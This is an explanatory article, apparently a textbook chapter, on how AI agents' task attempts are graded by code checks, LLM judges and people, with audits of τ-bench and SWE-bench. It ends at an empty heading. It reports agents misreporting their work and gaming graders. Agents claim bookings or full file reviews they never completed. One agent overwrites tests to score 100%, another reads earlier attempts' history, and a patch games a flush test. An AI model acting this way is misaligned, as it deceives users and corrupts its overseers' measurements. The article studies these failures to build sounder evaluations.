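# Grading AI agents' task attempts with automated checks and AI models

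## What a grader does in testing and in training

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. It can search a database, edit files or click through a website, and it usually finishes by telling the user that the job is done. Developers must check whether that is true, often for thousands of runs at a time, so they rely on graders. A grader is anything that turns a run into a verdict or a score. Some graders are people, but most are programs that inspect the result or language models that read it. Developers use the verdicts both to report what a model can do and to train it further.

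### One attempt, from instruction to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of simulated customer-service tasks and the complete record of one flight booking. A task is one problem with a starting environment, instructions and a standard of success. For the booking, the environment was an airline database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with tools for reading and changing it. The agent also received the airline's written policy. A second language model played the customer, Mia Li. Its instruction, hidden from the agent, was to ask for the cheapest one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m., with three bags and no insurance, and to pay with Li's two travel certificates if possible.

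An attempt is one run of an agent at a task, which other writers call a trial, rollout or episode. This one went smoothly. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked for a user ID and the trip details, looked up the customer's profile and searched for direct flights, but both left too early. It then searched for connections and offered two evening routes through Atlanta, and the customer chose the cheaper one at $255. Airline policy allows one certificate per reservation, so the agent proposed using $250 from the larger certificate and charging $5 to a credit card. Once the customer agreed, the agent called the booking tool, which wrote a reservation into the database and returned a copy. In its last message, the agent told the customer that the flight "has been successfully booked".

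The software that sets up the environment, runs the attempt, calls the grader and stores the score is the harness. By now it held a transcript, meaning the full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It also held an outcome, the state of the environment when the attempt ended. The τ-bench grader is ordinary code and works mainly on the outcome. For each task the benchmark's developers had written a reference solution, a known correct result, in this case the exact booking call that a correct agent would make. The code compares the final database with the one that the reference solution produces. The full formula is

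*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>,

where the first factor is 1 if the two databases are identical and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. One retail task, for instance, requires the strings "54.04" and "41.64" to appear somewhere in the agent's replies. Mia Li's task lists no such strings, so the database alone decided. It matched, and the attempt scored 1.

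The agent's final message rightly had no effect on that calculation, because the agent could have written the same message if the booking tool had returned an error or if it had never called the tool. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same case to define an outcome. The agent may write that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

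Agents often claim to have done things they have not done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined public records from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, for eight recent model families. On the airline tasks, 393 of 1,797 attempts failed, and in 45% of those failures, or roughly one attempt in ten overall, the closing message claimed an action that had not happened. The count is approximate because it depends on matching phrases such as "has been processed", though human labels agreed with the phrase-matching on 91.5% of a 200-attempt sample. Across all the domains, the share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained specifically to reason at length.

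Something similar happens when the task is to read files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

### Code, models and people as graders

An automated check is a grader written as ordinary code, such as the database comparison above or a software test suite. Automated checks are fast and cheap to run, they give the same answer every time, and a developer can see why an attempt failed. Building the task and its check is more expensive. Barber and Denain report from interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks that the price is usually $200 to $2,000 per task, and can reach $20,000 for complex software work.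 Automated checks also accept only the variations that their programmers foresaw. Anthropic describes one that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

A model-based grader, or LLM judge, is a language model prompted or trained to give the verdict. It often works from a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks one by one. If an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer, a database query can confirm the refund, but judging whether the agent explained the resolution clearly or showed any sympathy requires reading its replies. A model can do this at a scale people cannot. It is slower and more expensive than code (Advani puts one judge call at about four seconds), and it may return different verdicts on the same attempt. Its verdicts also have to be compared with those of human graders to find out how far to trust it.

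Human experts usually serve as that standard of comparison. They are slow and expensive, and on long attempts they are less reliable than the phrase "gold standard" suggests. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a system for reviewing coding agents, describes applying a multi-page rubric to a long record as "exhausting and error-prone". It also reports an impression from informal trials that a model agreed with the human annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other. Informal trials are weak evidence, but the complaint about fatigue is plausible.

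*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two kinds of grader on 120 tasks in which agents operated desktop software. Human annotators judged each finished attempt, and then an automated check and a model-based grader scored it against the same checklist. The automated check matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the model on 95. The gap arose mostly because code could query the application's final state, whereas the model was given only a narrow window of the terminal and had to infer the rest. The comparison somewhat favours code, because it included only tasks for which someone had managed to write a check. Anthropic's advice is roughly in line with these results: code wherever it is sufficient, models where the task needs judgement or flexibility, and people sparingly, to validate the other two. A single task can combine graders, either by requiring every one to pass or by setting a threshold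 on a weighted total.

### Wrong verdicts and empty scores

A grader can accept an attempt that did not do the task (a false pass) or reject one that did (a false fail).

The grader in the booking example can wrongly pass an attempt. Airline policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. An agent that skipped this step but booked the right flight would leave an identical database and score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Even in the successful attempt, the agent never asked how many bags the customer had. It entered three, the free allowance for a gold member in economy, which happened to match the hidden instruction. This was hardly misconduct, since the customer approved a summary that mentioned three free bags, but comparing databases cannot show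 whether the agent asked for the number or assumed it.

False fails can distort scores just as much. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the test had over-strict number matching, ambiguous instructions and some tasks that no one could reproduce exactly. After repairs to the test, and with less restrictive software around the model, it scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much each change contributed, so it is unknown how much of the 53-point increase came from fixing the grader.

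Some cases are hard to label. The same model once "failed" a τ²-bench booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Whether that was a false fail depends on whether the task was to help the customer or to apply the policy as its designers understood it. Improving the grader's code would not settle that question.

Correct verdicts are also only half of what a meaningful score needs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a paper that sets out a checklist for benchmark builders, separate two conditions:

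- **Outcome validity:** the verdict matches real success. The grader passes an attempt if, and only if, the agent did the task.
- **Task validity:** success requires the ability being tested. An agent can do the task if, and only if, it has that ability.

False passes and false fails violate outcome validity. Task validity can fail even when the grader works as its programmer intended. Some τ-bench airline tasks contain a request that policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is an unchanged one. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, ahead of a GPT-4o agent at about 35%, although it could not look up a ticket or read a fare rule. (One could also call these false passes, if declining a request includes telling the customer so.) Task validity can also fail because capable agents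 are unable to pass. In WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, limits on how often an agent could contact the sites stopped agents from completing tasks regardless of their ability.

Such flaws are common in widely used benchmarks. Of ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys. Sierra, which created τ-bench, has since added fixes to the benchmark's newer version.

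### One verdict, two uses

In testing, the harness averages the verdicts. Each τ-bench attempt scores 0 or 1, so the mean is a success rate, 35.2% for GPT-4o on the original airline tasks. Other summaries of the same zeros and ones answer different questions. If an agent passes *c* out of *n* attempts at a task, an estimate of its chance of passing *k* times in a row is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

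where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The better-known pass@*k* estimates the chance of at least one pass in *k* tries. Take three passes in four attempts. Of the six possible pairs, three contain two passes, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one pass, so pass@2 is 100%. An airline would care about the first figure, and on the retail tasks it was sobering: GPT-4o passed about 61% of single attempts, but its chance of passing the same task eight times running was under 25%.

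Reinforcement learning uses the same verdict to change the model. The model attempts a task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The score is called the reward when it is used this way. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the documentation for a customer training service that the company is now winding down, states that the service uses the same set of graders as the company's evaluation tools.

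Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a booking and two pass, so the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the algorithm, each passing attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each failing one 0.25 below it. The algorithm pushes the model toward the passing attempts and away from the failing ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

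Most of the demand is also for training. An employee at one startup that builds these tasks guessed that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. The training algorithm receives only the score, with no information about how the agent earned it. A false pass in a benchmark inflates an average, but in training it also makes the agent more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned the pass. Interviewees therefore ranked resistance to reward hacking as their first test of quality. In reward hacking, a model raises its grade without doing what the task was meant to require.

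### Why long attempts are harder to grade

A grader can check a multiple-choice answer by comparing one letter with another, but an agent can take many acceptable routes through a task. The booking agent could have searched for connections first, or asked about payment at the start, without doing a worse job. Anthropic found that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls was too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not anticipated, so it advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

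That advice works best when only one result is right. τ-bench's developers achieved this by repeatedly running an agent on each customer instruction and rewriting the instruction to remove ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times to find any that agents never passed, since those tasks might be faulty. But most real jobs have many good results. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) says that grading an agent that builds a complete software project from a description takes hundreds of test cases, too many to rely on people to write them all.

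The agent also changes the environment the grader depends on. Mia Li already had three other reservations. A check for only the new booking would pass an agent that made it but cancelled one of the others, so a sound check also has to cover what should have stayed the same. Traces of one attempt can also leak into the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

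A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at the first step, yet a strict grader gives both of them 0. The tools in OpenAI's *Graders* guide can return any grade from 0 to 1 so that they can give partial credit. Somebody still has to decide how much credit the first two steps deserve, and a customer who didn't get the refund might reasonably say none.

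Reading the transcripts would resolve many of these doubts, and Anthropic's rule is to distrust a score until someone has read some of them, but there can be too much text to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single run of an AI research task that generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), or roughly ten million English words. The main agent had started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to read a sample instead, and to include attempts that are likely to have been misgraded: successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that stopped close to a limit, and hard tasks passed by a model that failed easy ones. Length is also a problem for a model-based grader given the whole transcript,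 since *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) notes that models become less accurate as their input grows and as the relevant evidence moves toward the middle of it.

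## Writing automated checks of the result

An automated check usually runs after the agent has stopped, so it can test only what the agent left behind. That might be changed code, a changed database, files and settings on a computer, a written answer or a program that computes numbers. Each needs a different kind of check, and each kind misses different errors.

### Tests for changed code

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real issue reports in popular Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives a report and the code from before the developers fixed the problem. The grader then runs the project's tests on the agent's version. Some tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the agent fixed the problem. Others pass both before and after that fix, and they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The attempt passes only if all these tests pass.

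These tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to write down. Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a plotting library, where the issue concerned fitting a curve to data with missing values. The test blanked out the same five rows in both columns, *x* and *y*. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and passed, because the remaining values still lined up. But if *x* lacks a value in row 3 and *y* lacks one in row 7, the patch fits a curve to mismatched pairs.

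A test can also pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an attempt to fix a bug in the web framework Django. A wrapper around an output stream did nothing when its flush command was called (flushing sends on any text still waiting in memory). The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes again and then checks whether anything flushed the underlying stream. An agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-30B left the flush command broken but made every write trigger a flush, which satisfied the test. Its patch also crashed on output objects that accept text but have no flush function.

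Other tests are too narrow, often because they require details of the reference solution that the instructions never mention. In one task described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two agents followed the instruction to fall back on a folder's name and reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removed ".app". *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists a related fault, in which tests import helper functions by the names used in the reference solution. A correct patch fails these tests if it names the helper differently.

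### Changed records, files and settings

The τ-bench grader compares the whole final database with the expected one, so it also catches changes that nobody asked for. The drawback is that only one final database counts as correct.

That is a problem when the rules are unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench depend on policy passages that a competent person could read in more than one way. One passage allows a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one task, the expected database contained a $150 certificate and an unchanged booking. In one attempt, GPT-5 took the change to be a precondition, so it changed the flights and then issued the expected $150 certificate. It scored zero because of the flight change. The other 11 attempts at that task by three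 models also scored zero, though several of those failed for reasons unrelated to the policy.

GPT-5 passed 32% of attempts on the seven tasks and 64.5% on the rest, while the other two models' pass rates were only about five percentage points lower on the seven tasks. Cao argues that this suggests the tasks were ambiguous, because tasks that were just hard should have lowered the strongest model's pass rate the least. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since each model made only 28 attempts on the seven tasks.

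*Agent-Diff* (2026), a set of 224 tasks in workplace software, grades the difference between the software's state before and after an attempt. This focuses the check on what the agent changed, but the developer must still decide which changes are acceptable.

WebArena's tasks take place on working copies of websites. According to Anthropic, its checks cover the address and content of the page the agent reached. For tasks that change data, they also query the site's backend, because a confirmation page can appear even if no order went through. OSWorld extends this approach to a whole desktop computer, with scripts that read files, application settings, databases and the properties of items on the screen.

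In both benchmarks, the scripts check only what the task was supposed to change, so an agent that saved a spreadsheet correctly but also deleted the folder next to it could pass. When Zhu and colleagues assessed OSWorld, some of its scripts also located information on live websites by its position or label in the page's code, and redesigns had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks. They estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. That equals 13 out of 46, so it looks like the largest possible loss, which assumes the agent would pass every broken task once repaired.

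### Written answers and numerical code

The simplest check for a written answer compares text. Whole-string matching requires the reply to equal the expected answer, so it rejects a correct answer with an extra word. Partial matching looks for the expected text anywhere in the reply, so it tolerates extra words, but if the expected text is "54.04", it would also accept "the refund is not 54.04". A required string as short as the "4" in one type of τ-bench task will appear by accident in many long replies.

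Partial matching also rewards an agent for listing everything. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that printed the entire database, and it passed 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6% of its retail tasks. Most of those passes came from tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Printing the database added only 2 percentage points on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the retail tasks.

Structured answers have similar problems. In BIRD, agents translate questions into SQL, a database query language, and the check compares the results of the agent's query with those of a reference query. One question is which country has the smallest population. If several countries tie, a reasonable query could return all of them or just one, but the check accepts only what the reference query returns. WebArena uses a language model to grade some answers to avoid this rigidity, with mixed results. On a question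 about a journey of 63 minutes, the model accepted a reply that gave the two legs as 45 and 8 minutes, which total 53.

Numerical code may not have a single answer that a check can store. In KernelBench, the agent writes GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a mathematical operation quickly on a graphics processor. The check runs the agent's kernel and a trusted implementation on the same random inputs and compares the outputs.

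The choice of inputs affects whether a check can catch a wrong kernel. For example, a kernel might be meant to compute relu(*x* − 2), where relu(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. If every *x* in the test lies between 0 and 1, the correct output is always 0, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns zeros will pass. For the mean of softmax(*x*), no choice of inputs helps. Softmax turns *n* numbers into positive values that sum to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*, and a kernel that just returns 1/*n* will pass.

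KernelBench also varied only the numbers in its inputs, never the size of the arrays or their arrangement in memory. To estimate the effect, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write extra tests, which they verified by hand. When they ran these tests on a published collection of AI-written kernels, the share judged correct was 31 percentage points lower than with KernelBench's check.

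### Testing the check before using it

Many of these faults come to light if the developer runs the check on attempts whose correct verdict is already known.

If the **reference solution** passes, the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one correct result. The developer should rerun it periodically, because software packages and websites change. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 for *Benchmarks as Software* and found 28 that needed repair, although people and models had reviewed all the tasks before release. In 43% of those 28, something outside the task had changed. Cheaper language models that looked for such changes often disagreed with one another, so the team relied on rerunning the reference solutions. In 29%, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight, and the repairs gave each reference solution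 at least one and a half times what it needed.

A reference solution can run without errors and still be the wrong answer, particularly if one person wrote both the solution and the check. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of 580 customer-service tasks, combined automatic replays of its reference runs with a manual review of every task. The review found 101 tasks that needed correction.

**It helps to test a check with an agent that does nothing, then with some near misses.** In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents repair failing online services. Every experiment repeats two runs, one with a scripted fix and one with an agent that takes no action. On every task in the paper's reported experiment, the fix scored 1.0 and the idle agent scored 0.0.

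Attempts that are almost right are a harder test of a grader. In *Veritas*, a paper on generating checks automatically, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) needed to know which existing graders they could trust. They tried the graders on a booking run without its last database change, a correct patch with one line missing, a solution script cut short, and a correct set of files with one corrupted. They also removed individual checks from some graders to see whether any verdict changed. If no verdict changes, the trial attempts don't test the removed check.

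**Checks should accept correct answers in different forms.** *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a repaired set of data-processing tasks, now treats "true" and 1 as equal, accepts percentages written as decimals, and ignores row order unless the instructions specify one. Zhang and colleagues tell their system to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right answers from wrong ones, for instance by checking the type of an error message rather than its exact wording. Loosening a check does not help when it is unclear what the correct answer is. When human experts interpreted 30 disputed columns in ELT-Bench, pairs of experts agreed only 57.8% of the time on average, and *ELT-Bench-Verified* removed the columns.

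The CORE-Bench case shows how much such faults may matter in combination. The grader rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…, a difference of about 0.005%. Rounding the key to the number of decimals in the agent's answer would have solved that. Some tasks also involved randomness, so even a correct rerun could give a different figure from the answer key, and a fair check would have had to accept a range. The agent software changed too, so only running the old software on the repaired test would have shown how much of the rise in score was due to the repairs.

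**Tasks that no agent passes need investigation.** Anthropic advises that if the strongest models never pass a task in 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. A person can find out by trying it, as a human did for selected τ-Emotion-Bench tasks that the models had failed every time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a way to sort failures using transcripts. A language model checks first whether the agent broke an explicit rule and then whether it reasonably followed the user's instructions. If the agent broke no rule and reasonably followed the instructions, the task may be at fault.

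Unexpected passes deserve the same attention. Before adding tasks, *HealthAgentBench* (2026) ran several leading agents on them and reviewed the transcripts. It sent a task back for redesign if an agent had found a shortcut or more than one answer was reasonable.

**The instructions should state everything the check requires.** Omitting a requirement was the most common fault in Terminal-Bench 2.0, present in 57% of the tasks that needed repair. One task was to optimise a database query, and its check required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. In some tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored worse than models that ignored it.

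One unclear sentence in a prompt can affect results across a benchmark. In AppWorld, where agents do errands in simulated apps, some tasks require an action and no written answer. One version of the prompt did not make this clear, and many agents did the work but then submitted a report, so they automatically failed. *Harness as a Language* (2026) attributes failures on 14.9% of tasks to this mistake alone. With a clearer description, one agent in 1,251 made it.

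Language models can help with this comparison. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses a model to read the instructions, the reference solution and the grading script before any agent runs, but experts still have to judge what it finds. Their judgment seems necessary, since about 43% of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues' own AI-assisted review flagged were not among those finally repaired.

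The repairs to Terminal-Bench raised at least one agent's score by more than 10 percentage points and slightly lowered the scores of the two weakest agents. Some agents moved by up to three places in the rankings, but the overall order changed little. Faulty checks may therefore undermine claims about what an agent can do more than claims about which agent is better.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

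Zhu and colleagues turned advice of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 benchmarks used by leading AI companies, on faults that others had reported and on their own experience of building tests. One part covers the set-up of tasks, another the grading of outcomes and a third what developers should report. The items on outcomes depend on the kind of result:

| Result and method | What the checklist asks for |
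|---|---|
| Text, by string matching | Accept equivalent wording and extra words. With partial matching, also handle negation, reject lists of every possible answer and avoid answers that are easy to guess. |
| Text, by a language model | Show that the model is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people, and make it resistant to manipulation. |
| Code, by unit tests | Verify the tests, and measure their quality, for instance by how much of the code they run. |
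| Code, by generated inputs | Cover edge cases and all relevant types, sizes and layouts, using inputs that affect the output. |
| Code, by running whole workflows | Exercise every relevant part and get the same verdict each time. |
| Changed state | Allow every correct final state, check what should have stayed the same, and make success hard to reach by a trivial change. |
| Final answer to a reasoning problem | State the required format and make guessing unlikely to work. |
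| Score on a quality measure | Choose a measure that an agent cannot raise without doing the task. |

Applying the checklist to ten benchmarks exposed the faults in KernelBench's inputs and OSWorld's scripts described above. It also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming tasks, by overwriting the tests. The agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks. Because it passes the same tasks on every attempt, its pass^*k* on the airline tasks stays at 38% however large *k* is, whereas an ordinary agent's falls as *k* grows.

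Running such an agent costs almost nothing, but GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, was the only one of the ten benchmarks that came with a published result for anything comparable (a search engine).

The checklist's results depend on how accurately assessors judge each item. τ-bench's assessors credited it with having verified answers and accepting every correct final database. Cao's findings contradict the second judgement, and the 24 faulty airline tasks listed by Princeton HAL cast doubt on both. The assessors had relied partly on the developers' own description of how they verified the benchmark.

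Several of the ten benchmarks have since been repaired, τ-bench most of all. Princeton HAL offers a 26-task airline set without the faulty tasks. *SABER* (2025), a paper on safeguards for agents, came with corrected versions of the airline and retail tasks. Sierra's own update, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

However, Sierra did not change the policy. Cao points out that two revised tasks now interpret the same unclear rule in opposite ways. The rule forbids changes to the cheapest tickets but may allow them after an upgrade. The customer asks for the upgrade in one task and refuses it in the other. This avoids the ambiguity in those two tasks, but the next person to write a task involving the rule will still face it.

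Such corrections don't necessarily stop an agent from passing by doing nothing. In two other revised tasks, the agent should now withhold a certificate that the old answer key required. A correct attempt therefore leaves the database unchanged, and only a check on the agent's messages could distinguish a proper refusal from silence.

ServiceNow released WebArena Verified, a validated subset of WebArena, in 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a filtered subset of SWE-bench, but its tests still accepted some wrong patches, according to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite. Zhu and colleagues' own findings on SWE-Lancer, KernelBench and OSWorld apply to the versions available in 2025, and they warn that later releases may behave differently.

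They also used the checklist while revising CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications that was not among the ten. One attack makes a database pause. The old check searched the log for the command SLEEP without confirming that the database had executed it, and this flaw alone inflated scores by 32.5%. In another category, agents succeeded suspiciously often, and the developers found that the agents could directly contact a server that was supposed to be protected. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

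### Grading the result or the steps

Checking the result leaves the agent free to choose its own method, and is harder to fool than checking the transcript. Zhang and colleagues observe that the transcript is the evidence an agent can most easily fake. When the database and the transcript both contain evidence about a requirement, their system relies on the database.

Checks should cover an agent's steps because some duties, such as getting a customer's consent before charging a card, leave no trace in the final state. Refusals also leave no trace there. Django's flush test had a similar weakness, because it recorded that a flush had happened but not which command caused it.

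Step checks also introduce errors, though. In GPT-5's $150 attempt, the grader found both expected actions, and only the database comparison failed the attempt. A check for those actions alone would have passed an agent that had also changed the customer's flights. Requiring the exact sequence would also have rejected harmless variations. The sensible compromise is to grade the result wherever the final state can show it, and to add a step check only for a duty that the instructions state but the final state cannot record. For example, a step check can require consent before payment without restricting the rest of the conversation.

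### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

Carelessly designed partial credit rewards an agent for doing nothing. Suppose a coding task has two tests that the agent must make pass and 98 that already pass and must keep passing. If the score is the share of tests passed, an agent that changes nothing gets 98%, whereas it would get zero under a strict pass-or-fail rule. Partial credit has to measure progress from the starting state and penalize anything the agent breaks.

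Strict scoring, which requires every check to pass, is more likely to fail a correct attempt when a task has many checks. If each of 20 checks has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing a perfect attempt, the attempt passes with probability 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. With equal partial credit, each mistaken check would lower the score by only five points out of 100.

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components because it shows how far an agent got. This helps developers improve the agent. For a published success rate, all-or-nothing scoring is the better default, since readers will take a pass to mean that the agent finished the job. The harness can also store each component's result so that developers can still see partial progress.

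## Auditing automated checks for wrong verdicts

To measure how often a check is wrong on real attempts, auditors must regrade attempts it has already graded, using a more trustworthy standard such as stricter tests or the opinion of experienced engineers. Trying the check on a few known cases is not enough to estimate its error rate over thousands of attempts. Many audits re-examine only passes, which misses false fails, or only failures, which misses false passes. Audits also differ in how they chose their sample and in who decided what was correct, so their error rates are easy to misread. The best-documented audits concern SWE-bench and its successors.

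### Wrong patches that passed

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for false passes in two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks). They had GPT-4o write extra tests, for about $1.60 per task, and ran them on two versions of each program, one with the developers' fix and one with an agent's patch that had passed the official tests. If the two versions behaved differently, two of the researchers read the tests and the patch and decided whether the official tests had missed something. In the seaborn task from the previous section, for example, a new test left out values only in *x*, and one agent's patch stopped with an error.

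The official tests were too weak on 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. Among the patches that passed those tests, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong on the Lite tasks and 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong on the Verified tasks. These percentages cover only tasks with weak tests, so they are a poor estimate of the rate across the whole benchmark.

The software that reads the test results also caused wrong verdicts. SWE-bench's harness finds the name and result of each test by matching patterns in a log. In one Django task, the log had a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next, so the harness recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Repairing this software changed the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in each subset. It also exposed 64 wrong passes on Lite and 79 on Verified, some of which the extra tests had also caught.

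Together, the two repairs removed 176 passes from Lite and 169 from Verified. The scores on the Lite leaderboard add up to roughly 3,400 passes, so about 5% of Lite passes were false. The average Lite score fell by just over one percentage point, but many agents were so close together that 18 of the 44 changed rank (40.9%). On Verified, 11 of 45 agents changed rank (24.4%). Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%, and after the correction they tied at 53.6%. No agent on Lite moved more than three places, so the ranking there was still a reasonable rough guide.

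The method probably undercounts false passes, because it works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed and finds only the faults that GPT-4o's tests expose. It also cannot find false fails, because it is applied only to patches that passed.

### Faulty tests among the hardest tasks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks that rejected correct work. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any reported problem. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

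In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make the diagrams produced by pylint, a code-checking tool, show Python's type hints. The test file imports `get_annotation`, a helper function from the developers' fix, but the task description never mentions it. A working solution without that function therefore fails before any tests run.

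In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. In one case, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task describes only the function's failure to return zero as a root. (It should return zero for *x*<sup>5</sup> = 289 modulo 17, since 289 is a multiple of 17.) The tests check all three fixes, and OpenAI's models often made the described fix but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

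OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the 500, which is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives as an earlier estimate. An agent that solved every sound task and no faulty one would then score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

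A model can still pass a faulty task if it has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Tests that reject independent solutions therefore give an advantage to models that have seen the original one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

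### An 80% score with 30% of the tasks broken

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five software engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

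Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults in those tasks are missing from both counts. The filter may have missed lenient tests especially, since these are harder to notice than tests that reject good work. Even among the flagged tasks, the engineers chose weak test coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

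The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 219 are broken and 512 are sound, so even a model that passed every sound task would need 75 passes on broken ones. The model could also have passed all 219 broken tasks and only 368 sound ones, so its success rate on the sound tasks could be anything from 72% to 100%. By the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks.

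A model can pass some broken tasks. An incomplete fix can pass weak tests, and a model can pass an over-strict test by guessing or remembering the required name. A model can therefore score above 70%, and it would be a mistake to subtract 30 points from the published score. The useful figure would be the model's score on the sound tasks alone.

### Adding false passes to false fails

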